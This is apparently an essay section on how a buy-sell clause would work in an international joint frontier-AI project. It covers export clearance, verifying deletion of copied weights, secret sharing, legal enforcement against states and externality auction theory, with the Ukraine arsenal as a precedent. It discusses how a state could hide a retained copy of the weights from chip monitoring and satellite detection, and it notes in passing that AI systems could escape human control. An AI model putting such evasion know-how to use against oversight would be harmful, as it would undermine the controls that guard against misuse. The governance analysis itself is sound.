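Governments already give narrower kinds of advance clearance. The 2025 rule on weights would have largely exempted companies from 18 allied countries, including all eight of the smaller founders in MacAskill's draft. Since 2024 the United States has let approved companies trade much military technology with Britain and Australia without individual licences. Xie and Huang report that China's draft offers automatic licences for some joint research that uses foreign resources. But these arrangements help allies work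 together, whereas advance clearance for a buy-out would have to let one ally take the whole project away from the others. The US Congress might well refuse to name New Zealand as a possible sole owner of a frontier model. If it did refuse, the smaller founders would at least learn that the clause was one-sided before they signed it.

A government that grants clearance can also withdraw it. Turkey joined the F-35 fighter programme, the model for Belfield's proposed AI partnership, in 2002. Turkish companies made parts for the aircraft, and Turkey had paid for some aircraft of its own. In July 2019 it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system, and within days the United States removed Turkey from the programme in response. The aircraft built for Turkey stayed in the United States.

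TikTok's deal likewise collapsed in April 2025 over tariffs, which had nothing to do with the app. In a joint AI project, the disagreement that caused the deadlock could itself be a reason to withdraw clearance. If Britain and Japan blocked a deployment because they thought the United States was being reckless, they would be unlikely to want it to become the sole owner. Washington might conclude that partners who delayed an urgent deployment couldn't protect the model from rivals. After the June 2026 order, an American official said the government had lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If a government can lose trust in an American company that quickly, it could lose trust in a foreign partner too.

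Members could rely less on future permission by putting assets in place early. MacAskill's draft does some of this by dividing the encrypted weights among the founders and placing compute in several member states. The United States could revoke a licence overnight but would find it much harder to remove a data centre from Japan. Members would still need US consent for replacement chips, software updates and the contractor's American staff.

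The treaty could also make a refusal expensive. Suppose A names a price of 21 for half of a project worth 100, and B chooses to buy, which should leave B with 79 after paying A. If A's government then blocks the purchase, the treaty could require A to buy B's half for 79. A would end up with 21 whether or not B got permission, so it would have no reason to name less than 50. Cancelling the sale after a refusal would protect B from a low price but leave the deadlock in place.

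This penalty depends on someone establishing that the project is worth 100, which is difficult because frontier models are hard to value. It also depends on A's government obeying an order to pay. Most treaties that touch on security let a state put its essential security interests first, and some let the state decide what those interests are. The United States would probably insist on such an exception and could then invoke it to avoid the penalty.

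Advance clearance looks most workable between two members of similar standing, such as Germany and Japan in a project of their own. Neither would be the other's main supplier, and each could clear the other's staff over several years. But their chips would almost certainly rely on American technology, so the US government could influence which of them was able to run the model after a buy-out, despite owning no part of the project.

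## Handing over a model that can be copied

A restaurant owner who is bought out by a partner hands over the keys and can no longer cook there, but a state that is bought out of a frontier model could hand over the weights and keep a copy.

In one sense a model is indivisible. Two owners can't take half the weights each, because the model needs all of its layers to give a useful answer to any request. They can't split control over its release either. If the United States deploys a model that Japan wanted to hold back, Japan's refusal has no effect. A buy-sell clause would seem to suit such an asset, because it leaves one owner in charge.

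Anyone who has a model's full weights can copy them at almost no cost. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. A portable drive can hold that much, and a ten-gigabit connection can send it in about 13 minutes.

If a seller can secretly keep a copy, the price also no longer reflects what sole control of the model is worth. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a state that alone has it, and 40 to each of two states that both have it. State A names a price *p* for a half share, and both A and B expect the seller to keep a copy. The buyer then gets 40 − *p* and the seller gets 40 + *p*. B will sell at any price above zero, so A does best by naming zero. Each ends up with a copy and no money changes hands, which they could have arranged without the clause. In practice the buyer would also get legal title and a larger share of future profits,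 so the price wouldn't fall to zero, but it would cover only what the seller gives up.

### Has the seller deleted every copy?

A buyer should at least be able to check that it has received the right file, though this check would not show whether the seller has kept a copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how secure hardware could compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, and compare it with one from training. It estimates that this would take one to four years to develop.

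The nearest thing to a deletion test comes from research on small devices. An inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data back. If the device returns all of it, it had no room left for anything else. The test can fail if the device stores some of the data on a second device, and *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that researchers commonly assume it gets no such help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) found no earlier software protocol with a security proof that avoided this kind of assumption, and tries to weaken the assumption. Even a perfect protocol would only show that one machine was empty, so a state could wipe every chip in a data centre in front of inspectors and still keep a copy of the model on a drive elsewhere.

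Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training makes deletion harder to verify, because developers run many instances of a model on different chips and save snapshots of the weights as they go. Tamper-proof logs wouldn't be enough, since someone might still extract the weights from the hardware by measuring, for example, a chip's power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

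The partners could instead try to show that no copy left the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world, so that an inspector can later check for undeclared activity. This looks more promising than a search after the sale, because the partners could install the equipment together before the first training run. But it wouldn't catch someone carrying a drive out of the building, and the host state would control physical access.

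A treaty could also try to make a secret copy less useful. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests developing models that run only on specific hardware. Barnett's fallback is to monitor how states use their chips, but a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but might miss smaller ones. A seller could therefore use a forbidden copy for military planning or hacking with little risk of detection.

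The computers needed to serve a whole economy or train a successor would be much harder to hide than a copy of the model. The buyer could reasonably accept the seller's promise not to do either, since it would have some chance of catching a breach. That promise would protect the buyer considerably, because a model without a successor may lose most of its lead within months.

The seller could also leave a deposit, which it would forfeit if a copy were found. But if a copy is worth 10 to the seller and the chance of detection is 5%, the deposit has to exceed 200 to deter the seller from keeping one. That is twice what the whole model is worth to a sole owner in the example above.

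### Staff and data centres

Researchers take what they know with them when they go home. A business can ask a departing partner not to compete for a few years, but a state that has just lost its stake in a frontier model has strong reasons to build another. Barnett suggests that if governments restricted AI research, they could track researchers and interview them regularly, since few people can advance the frontier. He adds that this would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. After a buy-out, many of the seller's researchers would probably return to a country like that.

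The buyer would lose those researchers too. MacAskill's note for Forethought lists several threats that could bring the United States into a joint project, including a threat by other countries to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. A government that had just sold its stake at a price it resented could carry out that threat.

Know-how may also become easier to copy. As AI systems do more of the work of AI research, whoever has a model's weights also has a tool that can help build the next model. A seller with a secret copy would then depend less on the people who trained the original.

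Data centres have the opposite problem, because the buyer can't take them away. If the United States bought out Japan, it might acquire a stake in buildings, chips and power contracts in Japan. Japan could then tax the electricity, seize the site or switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten see an advantage in large monitored facilities because an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, but a buyer would see this as a weakness.

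A former member could also shut down the buyer's computers using the kill switches that MacAskill's draft treaty provides for, unless the sale removed its access to them. To be sure that no switch remained, the buyer would need to inspect every site, including those in the seller's country.

The simplest remedy is to leave the data centres out of the sale, so that each state keeps those in its own territory. The sale would be easier to close, but if the smaller founders bought out the United States, they would lose half the project's compute on the day they took control. They could build more data centres, but probably not before the model was out of date.

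### Weights split among nine founders

MacAskill proposes dividing the weights among the founders. The usual way to do this would be threshold secret sharing, which *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Raizes, 2024) defines as splitting a secret into *n* parts so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing. The founders could split the file itself or only the key that decrypts it.

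Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three founders should be able to recover it. The designer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each founder one point on it, at *x* = 1, 2 or 3, where the heights are 10, 13 and 16. Any two founders can draw the line through their points and find its height at *x* = 0, which is 7. A founder with one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could have any height at *x* = 0. To require six founders, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

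Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, any six founders could unlock the weights, so any four could prevent it. The United States has 52% of the equity but only one part. If it bought out the other eight founders, it would need at least five of them to hand over their parts. If Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan refused, the United States and the remaining four would have five parts, one too few. The four states that could block a deployment could therefore also block the closing of a sale meant to end the deadlock. The eight smaller founders could buy out the United States without this problem, because they could unlock the weights without its part.

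If all eight sellers handed over their parts but kept copies, any six of them could still rebuild the key, and there are 28 possible groups of six. (If the founders had split only the key, the group would also need the encrypted file, which members might not have guarded very closely.) The buyer would need only three of the eight to be honest, because if any three destroyed every copy of their parts, the other five couldn't rebuild the key. That is a much weaker assumption than trusting every seller, and it may be the best argument for splitting the weights.

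Even so, the buyer couldn't verify that the three sellers had destroyed anything. As Bartusek and Raizes point out, someone who holds an ordinary digital part can always copy it before deleting it. They prove that parts stored as quantum states could avoid this problem. The holder has to make a measurement that destroys the information to produce a certificate of deletion, so it can't pass the check and still keep a usable part. But the founders would have to preserve these quantum states for the life of the project, and probably no existing device can do that.

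A more practical technique is to refresh the parts from time to time, which changes every part but not the secret. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) credits the method to Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung. In the example above, the founders would add the line *y* = 2*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0. Their parts become 12, 17 and 22, and the key is still 7. A thief with the first founder's old part and the second founder's new one would get 3 instead of 7. *Pivot* (2026) describes a recent version in which every holder contributes its own random adjustment, so nobody has to trust a single organiser.

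Refreshing works well when one member leaves. If Canada sold its stake, the other eight could refresh their parts without giving Canada a new one, and Canada's old part would be useless on its own. But as *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) explains, an attacker who collects enough parts from the same period can recover the secret. The method therefore relies on holders erasing their old parts, and nobody can check that either. If all eight smaller founders sold and kept their old parts, they could combine them to recover the secret, and refreshing would not stop them.

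Splitting the key protects the weights only while nobody is using them. To run the model, someone has to decrypt the weights on many chips, and the state hosting those chips might copy them then. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests two ways to run a model while its weights stay split or encrypted, but leaves both to future research. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, argue that cryptography of this kind adds too much overhead at scale, and propose a method that adds less.

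The method splits the model into consecutive groups of layers, and each participant runs one group and passes its results to the next. Every so often, two participants with adjacent groups choose a random transformation. One builds it into its weights and the other builds in the inverse, so the changes cancel out and the model works as before. Both then discard the transformation. A group of layers copied before this change won't work with the adjacent group as it is afterwards.

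Long and colleagues tested this on two language models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. After 10,000 transformations, the models performed almost exactly as before, and applying one every 30 seconds slowed responses by 3%. Retraining could make layers copied at different times work together again, but it took at least 60% of the data needed to train a model from scratch.

This comes closer than anything else to a model that a seller can give up. Once a departing member had handed over its layers, a few more transformations would make its own copy useless to anyone without matching layers. But the method depends on participants discarding the transformations, and on no group of participants controlling more than a small fraction of the computers, whereas the United States would host half. If the project ran ten copies of each group of layers and placed them at random,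 there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one copy of any given group of layers was in the United States. A treaty could keep some layers out of the United States, but if the United States then bought out its partners, it would again depend on the sellers to deliver those layers. Frontier models are also probably at least a thousand times larger than the ones in the test.

### Who could order a state to deliver

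When a company refuses to complete a sale, a court can order it to transfer the shares, and can punish its directors if they disobey. The founding states would have no such court unless they created one or agreed to use an existing one. The International Court of Justice hears only cases that both states have accepted. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Britain each have a veto. An inspection agency wouldn't enforce the sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply with nuclear rules, but leaves enforcement to other states, mainly through the Security Council.

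State immunity limits what one country's courts can do to another country. Britain's *State Immunity Act 1978* bars courts from ordering a foreign state to carry out a contract or return property unless that state consents in writing. It also generally protects a state's property from seizure after a judgment, except for property in commercial use. Under the Government of Canada's *State Immunity Act* (2012), a state that accepts a court's jurisdiction hasn't thereby consented to orders to carry out a contract or return property.

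The founders could put their written consent to enforcement in the treaty, and they would be unwise to sign a buy-sell clause without it. That would remove a legal obstacle, but a judge in London still could not search a data centre in Virginia. Even if a court could seize a state's commercial assets, it would get money or buildings rather than the weights.

The dispute over the Argentine oil company YPF shows how hard it can be to hold a state to a promise to buy out its co-owners. When Argentina privatised YPF in 1993, the company's bylaws required the government to offer to buy out the other shareholders, at a price set by formula, if it ever took back control. In April 2012 the government seized control and began expropriating 51% of the shares, all from the Spanish company Repsol. The deputy economy minister, Axel Kicillof, called the buy-out rule a "bear trap" and said it would be "stupid"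 to follow it. Repsol settled for $5 billion. Two other investors, Petersen and Eton Park, which had held about 28% between them, got no offer and sued in New York.

Immunity didn't block the case, because an appeals court ruled in 2018 that Argentina's promise to buy was commercial. In 2023 the trial judge awarded $16.1 billion, or about 45% of Argentina's national budget for 2024, and she later ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares towards the debt. But in March 2026 the appeals court reversed the award by two votes to one. The majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Petersen Energía Inversora et al. v. Argentine Republic* (2026) held that Argentine law didn't allow the claim for damages, partly because of its rules on expropriation. According to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Second Circuit Vacates US$16.1 Billion Petersen Judgment Against Argentina*, the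 court accepted that Argentina had broken the bylaws.

The order to hand over the shares was overturned along with the award, as MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026) reports, so the investors' side has no judgment to enforce more than 14 years after the seizure. It has asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December 2026, according to Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise el* (2026).

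A treaty would be stronger than company bylaws, because international law doesn't let a state use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty. But a tribunal might still award only money. The YPF investors wanted money anyway, whereas a state that had bought a frontier model would want the weights and want the seller to keep no copy.

In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the International Court of Justice dealt with a dispute over documents and data that a state could copy. Australian agents had taken them in December 2013 from the Canberra office of a legal adviser to Timor-Leste. According to the Law Society Journal's *Timor-Leste v Australia*, the court ordered Australia to keep the documents, the data and any copies sealed, and to make sure that nobody used them to Timor-Leste's disadvantage.

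Greenwood (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Greenwood*, argued that Australia's attorney-general had already given a binding formal undertaking and that the court should presume good faith. The judges disagreed about whether Timor-Leste needed an order as well as a promise. With or without an order, it had to trust Australia to know about every copy and keep it sealed. A state that had bought out its partners would have to trust them in much the same way, with far more at stake.

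### Letting each side keep a copy

If nobody can make a seller give up its copy, the partners could let each side keep one. When they reached a deadlock, they would unlock the weights together, and each side would take a copy, check its fingerprint and leave. Each would keep the data centres in its own country. They would still have to divide the cash and debts, which is ordinary accounting.

Giving each state a copy of the model avoids most of the difficulties with a buy-sell clause. Nobody has to name a price, so it matters much less that the host knows more about the model or that New Zealand can't raise $1.7 trillion. There is also no buyer who could lose out if a seller secretly kept a copy. Enforcement is easier too, since a state that already has its copy doesn't need a court to get it. States would still need export licences, unless they had put the encrypted file in place beforehand.

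Separation also fits MacAskill's aim of preventing control by a single country better than a buy-out does, because several states would have the model. But the copies wouldn't be equally useful. The United States would leave with half the compute and probably most of the developers, and could start training a successor at once. New Zealand might have too few chips to make much use of its copy. The treaty could require the better-equipped side to pay compensation or lend compute, but the partners would then have to agree on a price again, although a smaller one.

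Partners who separate give up joint control. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, so that its members can slow down if development becomes dangerous. His draft forbids members to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. After a separation, each side would decide what to train and who could use the model. Each could also remove safeguards that the other thought essential, or miss a fault that the other had found and fixed. Thieves would also have more holders to target.

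The right to leave with a copy would also weaken the project even before any state exercised it. If separation needed six founders to unlock the weights, the four that had caused the deadlock could block it. Without that requirement, a state that lost a vote could leave with the model, so the voting rules would do little to restrain it. An independent custodian could hold enough parts to unlock the weights and release them after, say, six months of deadlock. This would give the founders time to settle, but a state determined to deploy the model could wait.

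How much this matters depends on the dispute. If the founders couldn't agree on which company should develop the next model, each side could take a copy and hire the company it preferred. But if Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan had blocked a deployment because they thought the model unsafe, separation would let the United States deploy it anyway.

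## What a forced sale does to the loser and to outsiders

If the United States bought out Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan instead of separating from them, the four would get money but no copy of the model, and would lose their say in how anyone used it. A buy-sell clause treats the price as full compensation. In most of the examples so far, a seller gave up only its share of the asset, but a state could lose much more if the buyer used the model against its interests. States outside the project could also suffer, and they would get no money. Economists call this effect an externality, a gain or loss that a sale brings to someone who doesn't get the asset.

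### When a seller does best by not selling

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, modelled auctions that cause such harms. A seller owns one indivisible asset that several buyers might want. If buyer *i* gets the asset, *i* gains πᵢ and each other buyer *j* suffers a harm of αᵢⱼ. The harm can differ for every pair, since a country may fear one neighbour much more than another. A buyer who stays away from the auction still suffers the harm if another buyer gets the asset.

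The total value of a sale to buyer *i* is

πᵢ − (the sum of αᵢⱼ over all the other buyers)

If this is negative for every buyer, the seller does best to keep the asset and charge the buyers for its restraint.

Suppose the asset is worth 10 to buyer X and 8 to buyer Y, but X loses 25 if Y gets it and Y loses 30 if X gets it. The seller can threaten each buyer with a sale to the other, so X will pay up to 25 and Y up to 30 to prevent one. The seller therefore collects 55 and keeps the asset. If it sold to X instead, it could charge X at most 35 (10 for the use of the asset and 25 for keeping it away from Y), and Y would pay nothing because X would have the asset.

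The seller never has to carry out these threats, but they work only if the buyers believe them. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the buyers do believe them and can't make side deals with one another.

The seller can also make mistakes if only the buyers know how much harm they would do. In one of the paper's examples, each of two buyers values the asset between 0 and 1 and would harm the other by between 0 and 1 if it got the asset. The seller can't get the buyers to reveal the harm truthfully, so it uses the average and sells whenever the higher value is above 0.75. If the higher value is 0.8, that buyer gets the asset even if it would do a harm of 1. States are unlikely to be more truthful about what they plan to do with a frontier model.

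### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

The paper's main example is Ukraine, which had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Jehiel and colleagues argue that the United States and Russia had little use for these weapons but feared that Ukraine would sell them to someone else. The two countries paid Ukraine, and it agreed to disarm.

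The paper lists a first American pledge of $175 million. In 1994 Ukraine got $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the nuclear weapons and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. Ukraine wanted $3 billion to finish the dismantling, while a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year.

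Later accounts confirm that Ukraine received compensation, but the totals depend on what one counts. Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* reports that by April 1996 the United States had committed almost $400 million to disarmament work in Ukraine. Smith and Talmazan (2018) put the American payment at half a billion dollars. Russia also supplied fuel rods for Ukraine's power stations to make up for the uranium in the warheads.

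The histories differ more seriously from the paper on where the weapons went. According to the paper, Ukraine dismantled its smaller, tactical weapons. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had all gone to Russia by May 1992, and that the last strategic warheads followed in June 1996. In 2000 Ukraine also gave Russia 11 bombers and 600 air-launched missiles to pay off a gas debt, according to the Federation of American Scientists. So Ukraine handed its warheads to a state that already had thousands, the outcome that worried Washington least, whereas under the theory it would have been paid to keep them.

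Russia, the buyer, turned out to be a greater threat to Ukraine than to the United States. In December 1994 it promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but it annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Jehiel and colleagues mention that a sale could harm the seller, but they leave this out of their calculations for simplicity.

It is hard to say whether Ukraine would have been safer with the weapons. Moscow controlled the launch system, and Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, argues that Ukraine couldn't have maintained the arsenal and would have lost Western support by trying. He also notes that few people in Kyiv in the early 1990s expected a major Russian attack. A state selling its share of a frontier model would find it just as hard to price what the buyer might do 20 years later.

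### A clause that has to end in a sale

Jehiel and colleagues don't discuss buy-sell clauses, but their reasoning applies to them too, as an invented example shows. Suppose A and B each own half of a model, and each values continued joint ownership, deadlock included, at zero. Sole ownership is worth 100 to A and 80 to B. If B becomes the sole owner, A suffers a harm of 120, and if A does, B suffers a harm of 150.

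A sale to A changes the total by 100 − 150 = −50, and a sale to B changes it by 80 − 120 = −40. Together, the two states would do best not to trade. But once either state triggers a Russian roulette clause, one must sell to the other.

At a price *p* for a half, B ends up with 80 − *p* if it buys and *p* − 150 if it sells, so it buys below 115. A ends up with 100 − *p* if it buys and *p* − 120 if it sells, so it buys below 110. Without the harm each suffers from the other's ownership, B would buy only below 40 and A only below 50. Most of the price therefore reflects fear of that harm rather than the value of using the model.

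If A proposes, it names a price just under 115 and B buys. (A could become the owner by naming just over 115, but would end up with −15.) If B proposes, it names just over 110 and A sells.

| Who triggers the clause | Price of a half | New owner | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| A | Just under 115 | B | −5 | −35 |
| B | Just over 110 | B | −10 | −30 |
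| A, when B can raise only 20 | 21 | A | +79 | −129 |

If both have enough money, B becomes the owner whoever proposes, because it has more to fear from losing, even though A would get more use out of the model. B pays about 115 for half of the model, when the whole model is worth 80 to it. A Texas shoot-out with rising bids wouldn't help, since A would drop out at 110 and B would win just above that.

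*Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that the winner of an ordinary auction can overpay in the same way when it is desperate to keep the asset from a rival. Such a bidder would sometimes do better to stay out, because the rival may then lose interest and a less dangerous buyer may win, but a partner bound by a buy-sell clause doesn't have that option.

The last row of the table combines this harm with a shortage of money. A names a price of 21, B can't afford to buy, and A gains 79 while B loses 129. B would pay A 79 or more not to use the clause, but it has only 20. Hellmann and Thiele (2012), in *A Theory of the Firm based on Partner Displacement*, describe a similar problem in business, where a partner leaves although it gains less than the abandoned partner loses. They find that renegotiation can't prevent this when the partners are short of money.

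With more than two states, the price also depends on who else might win. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe how the French food company BSN and Italy's Agnelli group fought for control of the mineral-water maker Perrier. BSN proposed letting Nestlé, a powerful rival, take control because BSN's boss feared the Agnellis more. Similarly, a small founding state in a joint AI project might accept a low price from one ally to keep the model away from another.

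### Why each side might trigger first

If A and B both have enough money, neither gains by triggering the clause as long as the other leaves it alone. But if a sale is coming anyway, each would rather name the price. A loses 5 as the proposer and 10 as the chooser, and B loses 30 as the proposer and 35 as the chooser.

Suppose A thinks B will trigger the clause with probability *r* unless A does so first. A loses 10*r* on average by waiting and 5 by triggering, so it should trigger if *r* is above one half. B should trigger only if it thinks A is at least 86% likely to do so, but B knows that A will act on a much weaker suspicion. If B believes A has become suspicious, it may expect A to trigger almost at once and decide to act first, and A can foresee that too. They could lose a combined 40 even though neither wanted a sale.

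The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of trap between nuclear powers in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational players could be driven to attack because each feared what the other feared. A buy-out is much less drastic than a nuclear strike, and partners can talk before sending a notice. But relying on trust would be risky when they are deadlocked over whether a model is safe to deploy.

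Partners rush to trigger the clause only when each knows fairly well how much the other values the model and what it fears. When they don't, or when the model's value may change before the chooser has to respond, choosing is the better role and each side would rather let the other go first. The poorer partner is an exception, because naming the price may be its best protection against a very low one. The richer partner may want to trigger the clause whatever it expects the other to do.

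### One state in sole control

For states, much of the harm would come from giving a single government control of the model. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought requires a two-thirds vote on the project's safety policy and on its limits on a model's values and behaviour, such as a limit that prevents loyalty to one country or person. A sole owner could rewrite the policy and drop that limit without anyone else's approval.

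A forced sale would also put outsiders at risk. The draft promises countries in good standing a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. If one state bought the whole organisation, those countries would have to trust it to keep these promises, despite having had no part in the sale.

MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy. Each member fears the others and will insist on checks, and would-be dictators are unlikely to lead most of the members at once. A buy-out would remove both protections. He also suggests that if AGI seemed close, some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war to stop the United States from building it alone. He admits that such threats are far from likely today, but a buy-out that left the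 United States in sole control would give other countries much the same reason to make them.

The effect of a sale depends on how much power the other members had before it. If the draft's two-thirds rule restrained the United States very little, an American buy-out of the other eight founders would mostly formalize the control it already had. A buy-out by one of the smaller founders would change much more.

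Joint control also has dangers. MacAskill worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and might fall behind, or make mistakes that let AI systems escape human control. It would also involve more people and governments, which could make secrets harder to protect. If the project switched off a model to repair a dangerous fault, deploying the repaired version would probably count as a major decision, so four founders could hold it up, while a sole owner could act at once.

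The temporary monopoly that MacAskill wants for the project might itself concentrate power. He contrasts it with development by regulated private companies, which would leave power less centralised. Someone who already objects to nine governments controlling the most capable AI may see a sale to one of them as a smaller step than the other eight would.

The Soviet arsenal is a discouraging precedent for joint control. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) reports that Russia at first wanted to keep the strategic weapons under a joint command of the former Soviet states, but this soon proved unworkable. Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* notes that a December 1991 agreement gave Ukraine a veto over the use of the weapons on its soil. President Kravchuk asked specialists for a "blocking button" to enforce the veto, but the idea proved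 infeasible. According to the historian Mariana Budjeryn, his veto depended on a general's willingness to consult him before obeying a launch order from Moscow. Ukrainian officials, however, told American diplomats that the weapons couldn't be launched without Kravchuk's order.

MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights are meant to give smaller founders a veto they can physically enforce. If these mechanisms failed, the founders would have joint control only on paper, and a founder forced out in a buy-out would lose less than it thought.

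### More states with the model

A sale could also increase the number of states or companies that have the model. A sole owner could publish the weights, license them or sell copies to anyone without the two-thirds vote the draft requires.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, examine resale. If the parties are patient and can't bind themselves for the future, the asset ends up with the same owner in the long run, whoever owns it first, and that outcome may be bad. They suggest that limits on resale may therefore be worthwhile. Their asset has only one owner at a time, whereas every copy of a model that a state sells adds another holder.

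The buyer would have reasons both to sell copies and to restrict them. In the example above, B pays far more for the model than it can gain by using it, so it might license the model widely to recover some of the money. But B paid that much largely to keep the model out of A's hands, so it would at least be careful about who got a copy.

The seller could be the greater risk. Members promise not to train frontier models outside the project in return for votes, profits and access to advanced chips. A state that sold its stake would lose those benefits and might start its own programme, perhaps with a secret copy of the old model. MacAskill mentions that democratic countries shut out of an American project could threaten to build a rival one, cut corners on safety or sell weights to China. A resentful former member might have the same options and would know much more about the original model.

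A poor state might plausibly sell what it can't afford to keep. In 1992, while the fate of its nuclear weapons was still unsettled, Ukraine signed contracts to supply conventional arms to Iran, which alarmed the United States.

### A hurried handover

A clause that requires the sale to close within 30 to 60 days would leave little time to transfer a frontier model safely. The buyer would have to replace the seller's staff, change who can access the weights, check every kill switch and learn about faults that the old team knew how to work around. Thieves would have more chances to steal the weights while both sides still had access. No state has yet handed a frontier model to another, so nobody can measure these risks directly.

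The withdrawal of Soviet tactical weapons from Ukraine is a rough comparison. Russia and Ukraine had agreed in December 1991 to finish it by May. In February Kravchuk suspended the transfers, partly because of tensions over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Pifer and colleagues report that Russian officials then warned that weapons left in Ukraine might be "destroyed at their current locations". Ukraine's defence ministry, still under heavy Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the civilian leaders' consent. It remains unclear whether the weapons had electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use.

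People involved still disagree about who guarded the remaining warheads. Budjeryn's book suggests that a Russian directorate controlled the stores. Ukrainian officials said in 1993 that their own personnel ran them, and retired Russian officers later told Pifer the same. If governments could be unsure who had custody of warheads in guarded bunkers, they could easily lose track of who had access to a model file.

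The strategic warheads left more slowly. The three governments agreed on terms in January 1994, and the last warhead reached Russia 29 months later. Pifer calls the process relatively smooth and credits American money and willingness to look for practical solutions. Partners in a joint AI project could also transfer the model slowly, but the buyer would then receive an outdated one.

### Letting either partner refuse

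The simplest remedy is to let either partner veto the sale. In the example, A and B would both refuse and stay at zero. Neither would need to rush to trigger the clause, and a rich partner couldn't force a poor one to sell for 21.

In *Partnership Dissolution, Complementarity, and Investment Incentives*, Li and Wolfstetter (2004) studied how a veto affects two equal partners whose skills complement each other. After they invest, one of them finds a new opportunity, which may or may not need the other's skills. Under an ordinary buy-sell clause, that partner can buy the other out cheaply and keep the whole profit.

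In one of the paper's examples, the figures imply that the business would be worth about 9.5 if the partners stayed together and 7.5 if they split. The partner with the opportunity would get half of 9.5, or about 4.8, by staying. By buying the other out for 0.7, it gets 6.8. It therefore breaks up a partnership worth keeping, and the other partner gets 0.7 instead of 4.8. Both partners expect this, so they invest about a fifth less than would be best. In another example, they overinvest by 60% so that such a break-up would be unprofitable.

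Li and Wolfstetter show that, under some conditions, a veto can restore both the right level of investment and the right decisions about when to break up. It can also lead the uninformed partner to reject every offer, including those that would benefit both partners. Protecting members' willingness to invest might be worth that risk in a project that needs them to pay for enormous training runs.

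A veto leaves the deadlock in place and turns the clause into little more than an invitation to negotiate. But the harm from losing the model should shrink as it ages, and ownership matters much less once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. A treaty could let either side refuse a sale only until then. At that point, though, the buyer would be paying mainly for data centres, legal title and a head start on the next model, and sole control of those could still be dangerous.

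### Asking outsiders

A veto for the partners doesn't protect anyone else. Suppose a buy-out would leave A and B better off by a combined 30 but leave three other states worse off by 20 each. A and B would both agree to it, although the net loss is 30.

The treaty could require the outsiders' consent. The owners would then have to offer them 60, which is more than the sale is worth, so the sale wouldn't go ahead. The three governments behind Urenco have a similar power over its sale, which may be partly why that sale stalled.

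It would be much harder to decide whose consent was needed for the sale of a stake in an AI project. Almost every country could claim that a change of ownership affected it, and each could hold out for a payment. A rival state that wanted the project to remain deadlocked would have good reason to refuse every sale. Giving the countries in good standing one collective vote might work better, since they would already have a stake in the project and a reason to want it to succeed.

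### Destroying the model

The partners could also agree to delete the model if they couldn't go on owning it together. Lu (2007), in *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design*, points out that destroying an asset differs from not selling it, because an unsold asset stays with a seller that others may fear. North Korea's neighbours, for example, worry that it will keep its nuclear weapons as well as that it will sell them. Such a seller can do better by committing to destroy the asset and collecting a payment from everyone who feels safer. Lu's analysis fits Ukraine better than the 1996 theory does, since Washington mainly wanted to prevent any new nuclear state, including Ukraine.

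In the example with A and B, suppose each would lose 15 from deletion, for a total of 30, compared with 40 or 50 from a sale. They would lose nothing by carrying on as before, so deletion makes sense only if joint ownership has become impossible or too dangerous.

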